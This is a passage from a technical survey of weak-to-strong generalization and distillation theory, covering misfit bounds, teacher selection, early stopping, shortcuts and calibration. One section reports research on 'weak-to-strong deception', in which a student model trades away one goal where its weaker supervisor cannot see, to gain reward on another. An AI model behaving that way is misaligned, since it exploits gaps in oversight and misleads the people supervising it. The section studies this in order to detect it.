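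1. The student's possible functions form a *convex* set, which contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A linear space is one example.
2. The true answers $f$ belong to this set.
3. Training finds the member $s$ that is closest to the teacher's answers $g$.

Write $\|a\|^2$ for the average square of $a$ over all inputs and $\langle a,b\rangle$ for the average product of $a$ and $b$. Now take a small step of size $t$ from $s$ towards $f$. The new point is still in the set, so it can't be closer to $g$ than $s$ is:

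$$\|g - s - t(f-s)\|^2 \ge \|g-s\|^2.$$

Expanding the left side, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\langle g-s, f-s\rangle \le 0$. The teacher's squared error is then

$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 - 2\langle g-s, f-s\rangle \ge \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2.$$

So the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit, $\|g-s\|^2$. In a linear space we can also step from $s$ directly away from $f$, which forces the inner product to be zero. The improvement then equals the misfit, as in the marking example.

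A developer can measure the misfit without true labels, but it shows only how much error the student avoided. A misfit of 4 could mean that the error fell from 5 to 1 or from 50 to 46. The second assumption also matters. When Charikar and colleagues simulated a model with worse features learning from one with better features, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its teacher.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. They showed that the student's cross-entropy with the true labels improves by at least the reverse KL between student and teacher. But the student must be trained on the reverse KL, whereas ordinary training on a teacher's labels minimizes cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL. The guarantee also requires a convex set of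 models, which the usual final layer of a classifier does not give, so they average the outputs of many such layers. The guarantee then holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows.

### Why accuracy does not rank teachers

Part of the truth may lie outside the student's space. That part adds a fixed amount $A$ to the student's error, even with perfect labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a projection student then has squared error

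$$A + \|Pe\|^2.$$

The teacher's squared error is $\|Pe\|^2$ plus the squared norm of the part of $e$ outside the student's space. Accuracy measures the sum, but only the first term affects the student.

In one example, $A$ is 2 and the two teachers have squared errors of 8 and 2. Each teacher's error lies entirely inside or entirely outside the student's space. The table gives the squared error of a student trained by each teacher.

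| | Larger error outside the student's space, smaller inside | Larger error inside, smaller outside |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the teacher with error 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Student of the teacher with error 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average of the two students | 3 | 6 |

The teachers' average error is 5 in both columns, but the students average 3 in one and 6 in the other. In the left column, the less accurate teacher produces the better student, which does as well as a student trained on true labels. In the right column, the same teacher's student is worse than the teacher.

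The same problem affects combining several teachers. Suppose one teacher has squared error 0.01 inside the student's space and 9 outside it, while another has 1 inside and none outside, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate blend of their labels gives the first teacher a weight of only 10%, and the student inherits a squared error of 0.81. The best blend for the student gives that teacher a weight of 99%, and the student inherits 0.01. Li and Cai prove that the ratio of the first inherited error to the second can be arbitrarily large.

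### Two worlds that look the same

If accuracy is a poor guide, a developer might hope to find the best teacher by studying the teachers' answers and the students trained on them. Li and Cai construct a case in which this is impossible without true labels. Their example is abstract, but it fits the marking tutor. Solutions vary in length, neatness and whether they include a diagram. Each feature is +1 or −1, independently of the others, and marks are relative to the average. The tutor's mark is

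$$2 \times \text{length} + 1 \times \text{neatness} + 1 \times \text{diagram}.$$

The student can't see diagrams, so it learns 2 × length + 1 × neatness. The deserved mark is ½ × length + 1 × diagram in one possible world and the negative of that, −½ × length − 1 × diagram, in the other. Each model's error is its mark minus the deserved mark.

| | Tutor's error on length, neatness, diagram | Tutor's squared error | Student's error on length, neatness, diagram | Student's squared error |
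|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams deserve more | 1.5, 1, 0 | 3.25 | 1.5, 1, −1 | 4.25 |
| Diagrams deserve less | 2.5, 1, 2 | 11.25 | 2.5, 1, 1 | 8.25 |

The student's squared error is 1 higher than the tutor's in one world and 3 lower in the other, even though the solutions, the tutor's marks and the student's marks are the same in both. The misfit between the two models is also 1 in both worlds, because they differ only on diagrams. The student does worse when diagrams deserve extra marks, because it ignores something the tutor marked correctly, but when they deserve fewer, ignoring them removes most of the tutor's squared error on diagrams.

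The size of the inherited bias is also unknown. The student's marks rise by 2 with length in both worlds, but this is 1.5 too much in one and 2.5 too much in the other. Training more students on the same tutor's marks would not help, because their marks would not show how much length should count. In this example, any method that judges whether the student improved without using true labels is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

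Comparing several teachers does not solve the problem either, because an error they all share does not show up in any comparison between them. Assumptions can sometimes replace labels, such as the assumption that we know exactly how each teacher learned from the truth. The Claude agents' expectation-maximisation method depended instead on the assumption that the student's untrained preferences were right often enough.

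Fortunately, it doesn't take many true labels to find out whether a student has improved. The improvement can be written as

$$\|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2 - 2\langle f, g-s\rangle.$$

Only the last term, the average product of the true answer and the difference between teacher and student, requires true labels. In the example, the expression becomes 6 − 5 − 2 × (±1), and the only unknown is whether diagrams deserve more or fewer marks. The number of labels needed grows with the variance of the label noise and with the inverse square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many labels. This number does not depend on how many features the student has.

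In one of Li and Cai's simulations, about 750 labels were enough to answer 256 unrelated questions of this kind, with a 10% chance of any mistake. However, a random sample can miss a rare kind of input. If the tutor's percentage mistake affects one question in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such question. To find a particular inherited flaw, a developer needs true labels on the inputs where it would show.

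### Stopping early

So far the student has either learned a pattern completely or been unable to represent it. Real students learn some patterns much faster than others. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which only the final layer learns. Starting from zero, the student has copied a fraction

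$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of the teacher's answers along a given pattern after training for time $t$. The number $\psi$ measures how prominent the pattern is in the student's features.

Suppose $\psi$ is 1 for one pattern and 0.01 for another. At $t = 5$, the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second. It has inherited 99% of the teacher's squared error along the first, but only 0.2% along the second. At $t = 500$, it has learned at least 99% of both. Early stopping therefore keeps out the teacher's errors on less prominent patterns, which helps if the truth lies mainly on the prominent ones. This could explain why Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall during training on weak labels.

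In Oliveira and Paquette's model, a student that never stops training ends up with exactly the teacher's error, but one that stops at the right time can reach an error on the order of the square of the teacher's, which is the best any stopping time can achieve. If errors are scaled so that always answering zero scores 1, a teacher's error of 0.1 could shrink to roughly 0.01. The result assumes an extremely wide student and a true function made of a single kind of pattern. If the function contains several kinds, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller.

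Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, find that students trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which updates the model after each example or small batch, filter errors in a similar way. Teacher error passes one-to-one along the patterns the student has learned, and the rest is heavily damped. They also distinguish random noise from blind spots, which are parts of the truth the teacher can't represent. Even if the student can represent those parts, it learns answers with them missing, and no amount of teacher-labelled data corrects this.

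The projection account gives the same result. Suppose neatness deserves marks, but the tutor ignores it. The tutor's error then depends on neatness, so it lies inside the space of any student that can detect neatness, and the student learns to ignore neatness too.

This assumes that the student starts with no knowledge of the task. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a pretrained student whose features also change during training. The task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher learns only the easy part. The student knows the hard part from pretraining and can learn the easy part from the teacher without forgetting the hard part. The student can therefore avoid the teacher's blind spot if its earlier knowledge survives training. Their proof covers two-layer networks whose first layer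 takes a single training step, so it does not show how long that knowledge would last over more steps.

### Limiting the size of the weights

*Regularisation* means any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Early stopping is one form, and *ridge regression* is another. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the model's weights, which shrinks its answers towards zero.

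Moniri and Hassani study a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression. The best penalty for the teacher is the variance of the noise in its labels times the number of input dimensions, divided by the number of training examples. With 500 dimensions, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.5. A teacher with a smaller penalty fits some of the noise, and the student can remove part of that noise by shrinking the answers further. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can never beat the teacher this way.

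The student's penalty has to be the right size. With more examples than dimensions, any sufficiently small penalty helps if the teacher's penalty was too small. With fewer examples than dimensions, the student's penalty must fall within a middle range, and in some cases no penalty works. A student can surpass even a perfectly tuned teacher if its penalty weighs less on the features that matter for the task. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining could provide this advantage.

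*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast errors fall as data grows. The student's error can't fall at a faster rate than the teacher's if the teacher is optimally tuned. With a badly tuned teacher, the student's error can sometimes fall at the best possible rate, even when the teacher's error stops falling.

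Shrinkage also complicates the comparison with a control student. In an example from Li and Cai, the true answer is 1 and the student's training always halves whatever answer it is taught. A teacher that answers 2 produces a student that correctly answers 1, because the teacher's error cancels the halving. A more accurate teacher would produce a worse student, and the control student, trained on true labels, answers 0.5. The squared error is 1 for the teacher, 0.25 for the control and 0 for the student, so the student has recovered 133% of the performance gap between the teacher and the control.

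### When more teacher labels do harm

More labels usually make a student better, but if they come from a flawed teacher, they can also make the student a more exact copy of that teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) isolate this effect in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule without early stopping or a weight penalty. The student ends up with the smallest weights that fit its labels.

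Suppose the model has two weights. The true weights are (1, 0), and the teacher has learned (1, 1). The teacher labels the input (1, 0) as 1. The smallest weights that fit this label are (1, 0), so the student is exactly right. The teacher then labels a second input, (1, 1), as 2. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both labels, so the student now has the teacher's error. In general, the student copies the teacher exactly once there are as many independent labelled inputs as weights.

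Too few labels can also do harm. If the only labelled input had been (0, 1), the student would have learned (0, 1), which is further from the truth than the teacher is. A shortage of labels helps only if the inputs tend to reveal more of the truth than of the teacher's error. Zeinalpour and Najafi find that it can't help when inputs vary equally in every direction, but can when the variation is concentrated in some directions, as it is in much real data. They model this concentration by making the variance in the $i$-th direction proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$.

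In very large models with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the student beats its teacher on average whenever the number of labels is a fixed fraction of the number of weights. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.4, that fraction must exceed a threshold, because below it the student loses too much of the ground truth. These results assume that the teacher learned from noisy labels.

Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the teacher. If labels are scarcer than features, the student improves on the teacher only when the number of labels is within a certain range. If features are scarcer, their number limits which of the teacher's errors the student can learn, and extra labels only make the student's estimates more precise. So extra labels pass on more of the teacher's error only if they let the student fit more patterns. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that a developer can add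 labels and adjust the learning rate so that the student still learns the same patterns. The extra labels then reduce the student's own estimation error without passing on more of the teacher's.

### How well this applies to neural networks

Most of these results describe a linear model on top of fixed features, trained with squared loss. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes its features too, and many of its answers are either right or wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues defend the simplification by citing evidence that fine-tuning a large language model behaves approximately like fitting a linear model. But Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues saw substantially larger gains from training the whole network than from training only a final linear layer. The linear theory must therefore leave out part of what happens.

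The projection account leaves out how often the student already makes an error, which matters in on-policy distillation. In the ErrOPD experiments, Li and colleagues started training from versions of a student that already ended lists early at different rates. Versions that made this error in at least 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 updates, but the error did not take hold when the student began at 0.05%. All the versions were the same model and could represent the error equally well, so the projection account would not explain the difference. The likely reason is that the student writes its own training text, and the teacher can't reinforce an error that almost never appears in it.

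Researchers have tested the link between misfit and improvement on real networks, but mostly with fixed features. Charikar and colleagues trained only the final linear layer of a pretrained transformer to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, using labels from much smaller transformers. The student's improvement closely followed the misfit. On one dataset, they also used the theory to choose among students of eight teachers, estimating each student's error by subtracting its misfit from its teacher's true error. This identified the best student, but the students' real errors were 3% to 19% higher than estimated. The method also needs true labels to measure the teachers' errors. In classification, Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that improvement closely matched misfit on language and image data when they used their reversed loss and averaged about 100 final layers.

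Burns and colleagues' experiments on full language models, with wrong labels at equal error rates, support the claim that equally accurate teachers can differ in value. Their tests with linear classifiers also fit the projection account. But all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open how often a less accurate teacher is the better choice in practice.

Some evidence from language models also suggests that too many teacher labels do harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues. In that study, adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher. This agrees with the theory's upper limit on useful labels, although the study did not identify the cause.

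The prediction about blind spots has less support. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on pretrained vision models with a trained linear layer, including one that estimated people's ages from photographs. The student's learned weights were concentrated on a few patterns, as their account of noise filtering requires. That test doesn't show whether a teacher's blind spot prevents the student from learning something that the student could otherwise have learned.

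## Shared blind spots, shortcuts and robustness

A student may share a mistake with its teacher before training starts. If the student makes the same percentage mistake as the maths tutor, the tutor's labels only reinforce it.

### Mistakes both models start with

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this kind of overlap limits what a student gains from a weak teacher. Raw agreement is a poor measure of overlap, because accurate models agree simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, is

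$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two hypothetical models with unrelated errors, which give the right option the same average probability as the real models and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models answer yes/no questions and each gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8. Then $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If the real models agree with probability 0.84, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean no more overlap than chance.

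The experiment used four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' study. The students, trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, gained most on tasks where the teacher and the untrained student were least similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation arises because a teacher that is far more accurate than the untrained student also differs more from it and has more to teach. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. This does not establish that lower similarity causes larger gains, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing what it can do.

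The accuracy figures are more informative about inheritance. On average, the untrained student scored 75.1%, the teacher 79.2%, the student trained on weak labels 82.5%, and the control trained on true labels 86.3%. The teacher, the control or both were right on 89.2% of questions. From these averages we can calculate the overlap between the teacher and the control as a percentage of all questions.

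| | Control right | Control wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 76.3 | 2.9 |
| Teacher wrong | 10.0 | 10.8 |

The control missed just over half of the questions that the teacher missed, although it had never seen the teacher's labels. If its errors had been unrelated to the teacher's, it would have missed about 14% of them. Some of the excess comes from averaging over easy and hard tasks. If the trained student also misses these questions, that isn't evidence that it inherited the errors from the teacher.

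The mistakes that could be inherited are in the bottom left cell, where the teacher was wrong and the control was right. The trained student got 71.9% of these questions right, so it repeated at most 28.1% of the teacher's errors there, or about 3 in every 100 questions overall. Some of those may be errors that arose by chance in training, which a second control would also have shown. In the opposite cell, where only the teacher was right, the trained student got 42.2% right. So a weaker model can also help the student answer some questions that it would have got wrong after training on true labels.

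### Inherited, or learned from similar data?

A control student gives the best evidence of where a shared mistake came from. Without one, a developer can still learn something from how confident each model is.

Researchers developed this approach while studying a problem they call *weak-to-strong deception*. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025) studied students with two conflicting goals, such as being helpful and being harmless. It tested whether, in areas the student knew and its teacher didn't, the student would make mistakes on one goal in return for more reward on the other. This pattern appeared in every setting tested. It is defined by where the errors fall and does not require an intention to deceive.

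Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, sort a student's errors by the teacher's confidence. Their test data consist of pairs of replies, one of which people preferred. A model's confidence score for a pair is

$$C = \sigma\big(\ell(\text{preferred}) - \ell(\text{other})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a reply, and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means that the model agrees with the human choice. With a threshold of 0.25, a model is confidently wrong if its score is below 0.25, and uncertain if its score lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

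Osooli and colleagues use "blind spot" to mean the pairs on which the teacher is uncertain, unlike the rest of this report. One of their measures counts the student's confident errors on these pairs. A broader measure also counts the student's confident errors on pairs where the teacher is confidently wrong, so subtracting the first measure from the second leaves the confident errors that both models make.

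The teacher was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. Each learned either by imitating preferred replies or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The table shows two groups of confident errors, each as a percentage of all the student's errors.

| Dataset | Teacher's training | Student's training | Teacher uncertain | Teacher confidently wrong |
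|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 4.0 | 9.2 |
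| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 7.3 | 22.7 |

The last column shows confident mistakes that the student inherited from its teacher. In the bottom row, these are three times as common as confident errors in the teacher's blind spots. With the imitation-trained teacher and the same student training, blind-spot errors are about twice as common as inherited ones. So the way the teacher learned can change which kind of error is more common.

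Confidence alone doesn't show where an error came from, though. Even an uncertain teacher had to choose one reply in each training pair, and a student can become confident in a choice that was nearly random. Errors in the first group may therefore still come from the teacher's labels, while those in the second may come from pretraining, since both models belong to the same family. The study had no student trained on human labels to separate these cases.

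There are also reasons to doubt the figures. The students chose the wrong reply in 47% to 56% of pairs, which is about as bad as guessing. The most striking result, 45.7%, also conflicts with the standard deviation reported in the paper. For that result to be correct, at least 22.7% of the student's scores in that setting must have been below 0.25. Given the reported average of 0.502, the standard deviation of the scores would have to be at least 0.137, but the paper gives 0.117. The sorting method is useful, but the 45.7% result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

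### Shortcuts

A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels in deserts may use the background to tell them apart. The background is a *shortcut*, or *spurious correlation*, a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Shortcuts fail on the *minority group*, such as cows in deserts.

In weak-to-strong training, minority examples can be scarce in the teacher's own training data, in the unlabelled data that it labels for the student, or in both. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed the effects of the two separately. Let $\ell$ be the minority share in the teacher's labelled data, $u$ the share in the unlabelled data and $t$ the share in the test. If the student has plenty of unlabelled data and represents backgrounds through features unrelated to the teacher's, the errors are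 proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } p + m(t-\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(u-\ell)^2.$$

Here $p$ is one plus the number of background features that the teacher mixes into its representation of the animal, and $m$ measures how far apart the two groups lie in those features. The table shows an example with $p = 5$, $m = 50$ and a balanced test ($t = 0.5$).

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, unlabelled data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
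|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 13 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 13 | 9 |

The student does best when the two shares match, even if both are far from balanced. With a balanced teacher and skewed unlabelled data, the student ends up worse than its teacher, and adding more of the same data doesn't help. The last row is surprising because balancing the data, a standard remedy for shortcuts, makes this student nine times worse than skewed data does.

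The teacher is most accurate when the mix of backgrounds is close to that of its training data. A student that lacks the teacher's background features learns the teacher's average answer over the unlabelled images. If those images have a different mix of backgrounds, the average includes more cases that the teacher labels badly.

The result also depends on the two models representing backgrounds differently. If the student represents them exactly as the teacher does, $u$ drops out of the full formula and the shortcut part of the student's error becomes $m(t-\ell)^2$, the same as the teacher's. No choice of unlabelled data can then remove that part of the error. The analysis assumes that both models could learn the right rule from enough true labels. A teacher that relies on backgrounds however much data it sees might pass on more of the shortcut than the formulas predict.

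Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets, training only the final classification layer of pretrained models. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the type of bird usually matches the background, and the minority of images where it doesn't make up 5%. When teachers had learned from balanced data, students' advantage over them grew as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When teachers had learned from data with the original skew, students beat them on all four datasets if the unlabelled data had the same skew. That advantage shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced.

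For mismatched data, Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training:

1. Train the student on the teacher's labels as usual.
2. Keep only the unlabelled images on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on the teacher's labels for those images, using the loss $(1 - s^q)/q$, where $s$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1.

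At $q = 1$ this loss is $1 - s$, which never exceeds 1, while cross-entropy grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. So when a student gives a wrong label very low probability, this loss pushes the student toward that label much less than cross-entropy does.

Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of the 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of mismatch. The other three all paired a skewed teacher with balanced unlabelled data. Compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, retraining raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 21% on Waterbirds, 8% on a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and 4% on a dataset of faces. These are relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

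With a skewed teacher, the second step improves results on the minority group partly by discarding minority images. The student tends to be less confident on these images, so discarding them brings the minority share closer to the teacher's. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the images instead of discarding some lowered accuracy on the worst group by 8.6 percentage points, while replacing the new loss with cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. However, the method relies on the student's confidence to choose which images to keep, so if the student confidently uses the same shortcut as its teacher, the second step could keep images that both get wrong.

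### Unequal errors across classes and groups

A student can improve on average while getting worse at the things its teacher does badly. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) found this in ordinary distillation, where the student learns from a mixture of true labels and the teacher's soft labels. The teachers were at least as large as the students, so none was a weaker model. But in the equal-size experiments, the teacher and the control were the same kind of network, both trained on true labels, so a student that beat the control had also roughly overtaken its teacher.

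The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and on a version of the CIFAR-100 image set in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The teacher and student were the same size.

| | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, ten worst classes | Skewed CIFAR-100, average | Skewed CIFAR-100, ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, true labels only | 76.38 | 23.64 | 43.22 | 2.33 |
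| Distillation | 76.35 | 22.02 | 45.39 | 0.87 |
| Distillation with a weight for each class | 76.57 | 23.22 | 48.57 | 4.20 |

On the skewed image dataset, distillation raised average accuracy by about 2 points but cut accuracy on the ten worst classes by more than half. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave a wrong class more probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

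The effect did not appear on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-100, where distillation improved both the average and the worst class. Distillation also improved the worst class on a skewed version of a simpler ten-class dataset, so having few examples harms a class only if the teacher also fails to learn it from them.

The last row of the table uses a separate imitation weight for each class. The weight is the average probability the teacher gives the right class minus the average probability it gives a wrong class, measured on held-out examples with true labels. The teacher therefore has little influence on classes it predicts poorly. This helped most on the skewed CIFAR-100, but on a skewed version of ImageNet it left accuracy on the hundred worst classes at about 1%, because reducing a bad teacher's influence can't replace missing examples.

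Distillation can reduce accuracy for some groups of people even when average accuracy rises. Lukasik and colleagues distilled a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. Average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found a more favourable result for fairness, again with teachers that were larger and more accurate than their students. They varied the *temperature*, a number that divides the teacher's and student's logits before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly, which gives the student more information about the probabilities the teacher assigns to unlikely answers. In one ImageNet experiment with 1,000 classes, the student's relative accuracy differed significantly from the control's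 in 77 classes at a temperature of 2 and in 408 at 10. It differed significantly from the teacher's in 314 classes at 2 and in 86 at 10. About 50 classes would differ by chance at the significance level they used, so at a temperature of 10 the student's strengths and weaknesses were close to the teacher's.

In this case the resemblance made the students fairer. One test measured the largest gap between gender groups in how often a model correctly or wrongly flagged posts as toxic. The gap was 4.8 points for the control, 1.6 for the teacher and 1.3 for a student distilled at a temperature of 9. The student may have learned from its teacher to treat the groups more equally, but that would not explain why its gap was slightly smaller than the teacher's. The experiments also don't show what would have happened with a less fair teacher.

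Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, did use weaker teachers. They measured fairness by whether a model gives favourable predictions equally often to two groups, and encouraged it by penalising any correlation between group and prediction. Ordinary weak-to-strong training passed on little trustworthiness overall. Fairness improved clearly when both the teacher's and the student's training included the penalty. This shows that a weak teacher need not prevent a student from being fair, but the improvement may have come from the student's own penalty. None of the three strategies they compared combined a student trained with the penalty and a teacher trained without it, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

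### Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Pawelczyk and colleagues also studied robustness to adversarial examples and distribution shift. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake, for instance by replacing a few words in a review. A *distribution shift* is a change in the kind of input, such as a different writing style. To make the teacher robust to adversarial examples, they trained it on both original and altered texts. To make it robust to distribution shift, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each word.

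Both kinds of robustness improved most when the student's training included the same measures as the teacher's. But a privacy technique that limits how much a model reveals about individual training examples showed no sign of carrying over from weak to strong models. So a developer who has made a small model safe in one of these respects can't assume that its labels will make a larger model safe in the same way.

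Improving on a weak teacher is harder when the teacher labels unfamiliar inputs. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist reading scans from a different machine. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and trained a strong student on those labels. The student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of the 19. Without a distribution shift, the student improved on its teacher as usual.

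Jeon and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The teacher's mistakes may become more regular on unfamiliar inputs, which would fit the geometric theory. For example, a teacher that confuses various animals in clear photographs might label nearly every blurred animal a dog, a rule the student could learn easily.

They did find that teachers vary much more under a shift. Twenty weak models that differed only in their random starting points had similar accuracy on familiar data but much more varied accuracy on unfamiliar data. Their method, RAVEN, takes advantage of this by training the student on a weighted average of several teachers' predictions and learning the weights at the same time:

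1. At first, all teachers have equal weight, and the student trains only on examples where they all agree.
2. Training then uses all the examples. It alternates between adjusting the student to fit the weighted predictions and adjusting the weights to bring those predictions closer to the student's.

Without the first step, the method could give most of the weight to whichever teacher resembled the untrained classifier. When that step was included, the most accurate teacher usually got the highest weight, although the method used no true labels. RAVEN beat the best alternative by 55% on images, 57% on text classification and 33% on preferences between replies.

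This works because the teachers make different mistakes. If all of them call a blurred cat a dog, every weighted average gives the same wrong answer. The first step also treats their agreement as a sign that the label is reliable, so the student learns the shared mistake first. In the main experiments the teachers had the same architecture and training data, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Jeon and colleagues also tried teachers with different architectures and data sources, which is a more promising way to avoid them.

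### What extra capacity can repair

Larger models reduce some of these problems, but enlarging only the student may not. When Lukasik and colleagues distilled ImageNet networks into students of the same size, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 3.8 points for networks with 18 layers, 2.6 points with 34 and 0.4 points with 50. When the teacher always had 50 layers, the losses for the same three student sizes were 1.0, 2.1 and 0.4 points, so larger students did not reliably lose less accuracy. The 50-layer teacher's knowledge of the difficult classes may have mattered more than the student's size.

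Greater capacity helps with shortcuts if it lets the student separate the animal from its background when the teacher can't. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, that difference keeps part of the teacher's error out of the student. It doesn't protect the student from a badly matched set of unlabelled images, and a wider gap between the models can create other risks. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, errors in areas unknown to the teacher became more common as the gap in ability grew. Training an intermediate-strength model first and using it to teach the strongest one helped only to a limited extent.

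When both models start with the same mistakes, more capacity may make those mistakes harder to notice. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The errors of more capable models were more alike, even after correcting for chance, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. If the trend also holds between a strong model and its weaker teacher, each new generation will make fewer mistakes, but its teacher will miss a larger share of them.

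Correcting those mistakes requires outside information, such as true labels, a program that checks answers, or a teacher with genuinely different training data. Collecting true labels only where teacher and student disagree would miss these mistakes, so some labels have to cover questions on which the models agree. The label filter in *Trust Functions* can make a small number of true labels more useful, because it can mark a weak label as doubtful even when the student agrees with it. But if the filter's true labels include no percentage questions, it has little basis for marking the tutor's answers to them as doubtful.

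## Whether misplaced confidence is inherited

A student can correct its teacher's answers and still copy its teacher's confidence. "Confidence" can mean the probability a model gives to its chosen answer, or a figure it writes out, as when the maths tutor adds that it is 95% sure. A model can be overconfident in one sense but not the other, and most experiments measure only one.

### Measuring calibration

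A *reliability diagram* sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the average confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model lie below it. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

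where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. Suppose a tutor gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 25 are right. The gaps are 20 points and 2.5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 13 points.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also measure how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

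A model's calibration can change while its accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. For example, *temperature scaling* with a temperature of 2 turns odds of 19 to 1 into about 4.4 to 1, which lowers confidence from 95% to 81% but leaves every answer the same. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) use this method to adjust a teacher's confidence. They also point out that cross-entropy with hard labels never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the top logit higher. A model can therefore become more confident long after its answers have stopped improving.

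### What a student learns from an overconfident teacher

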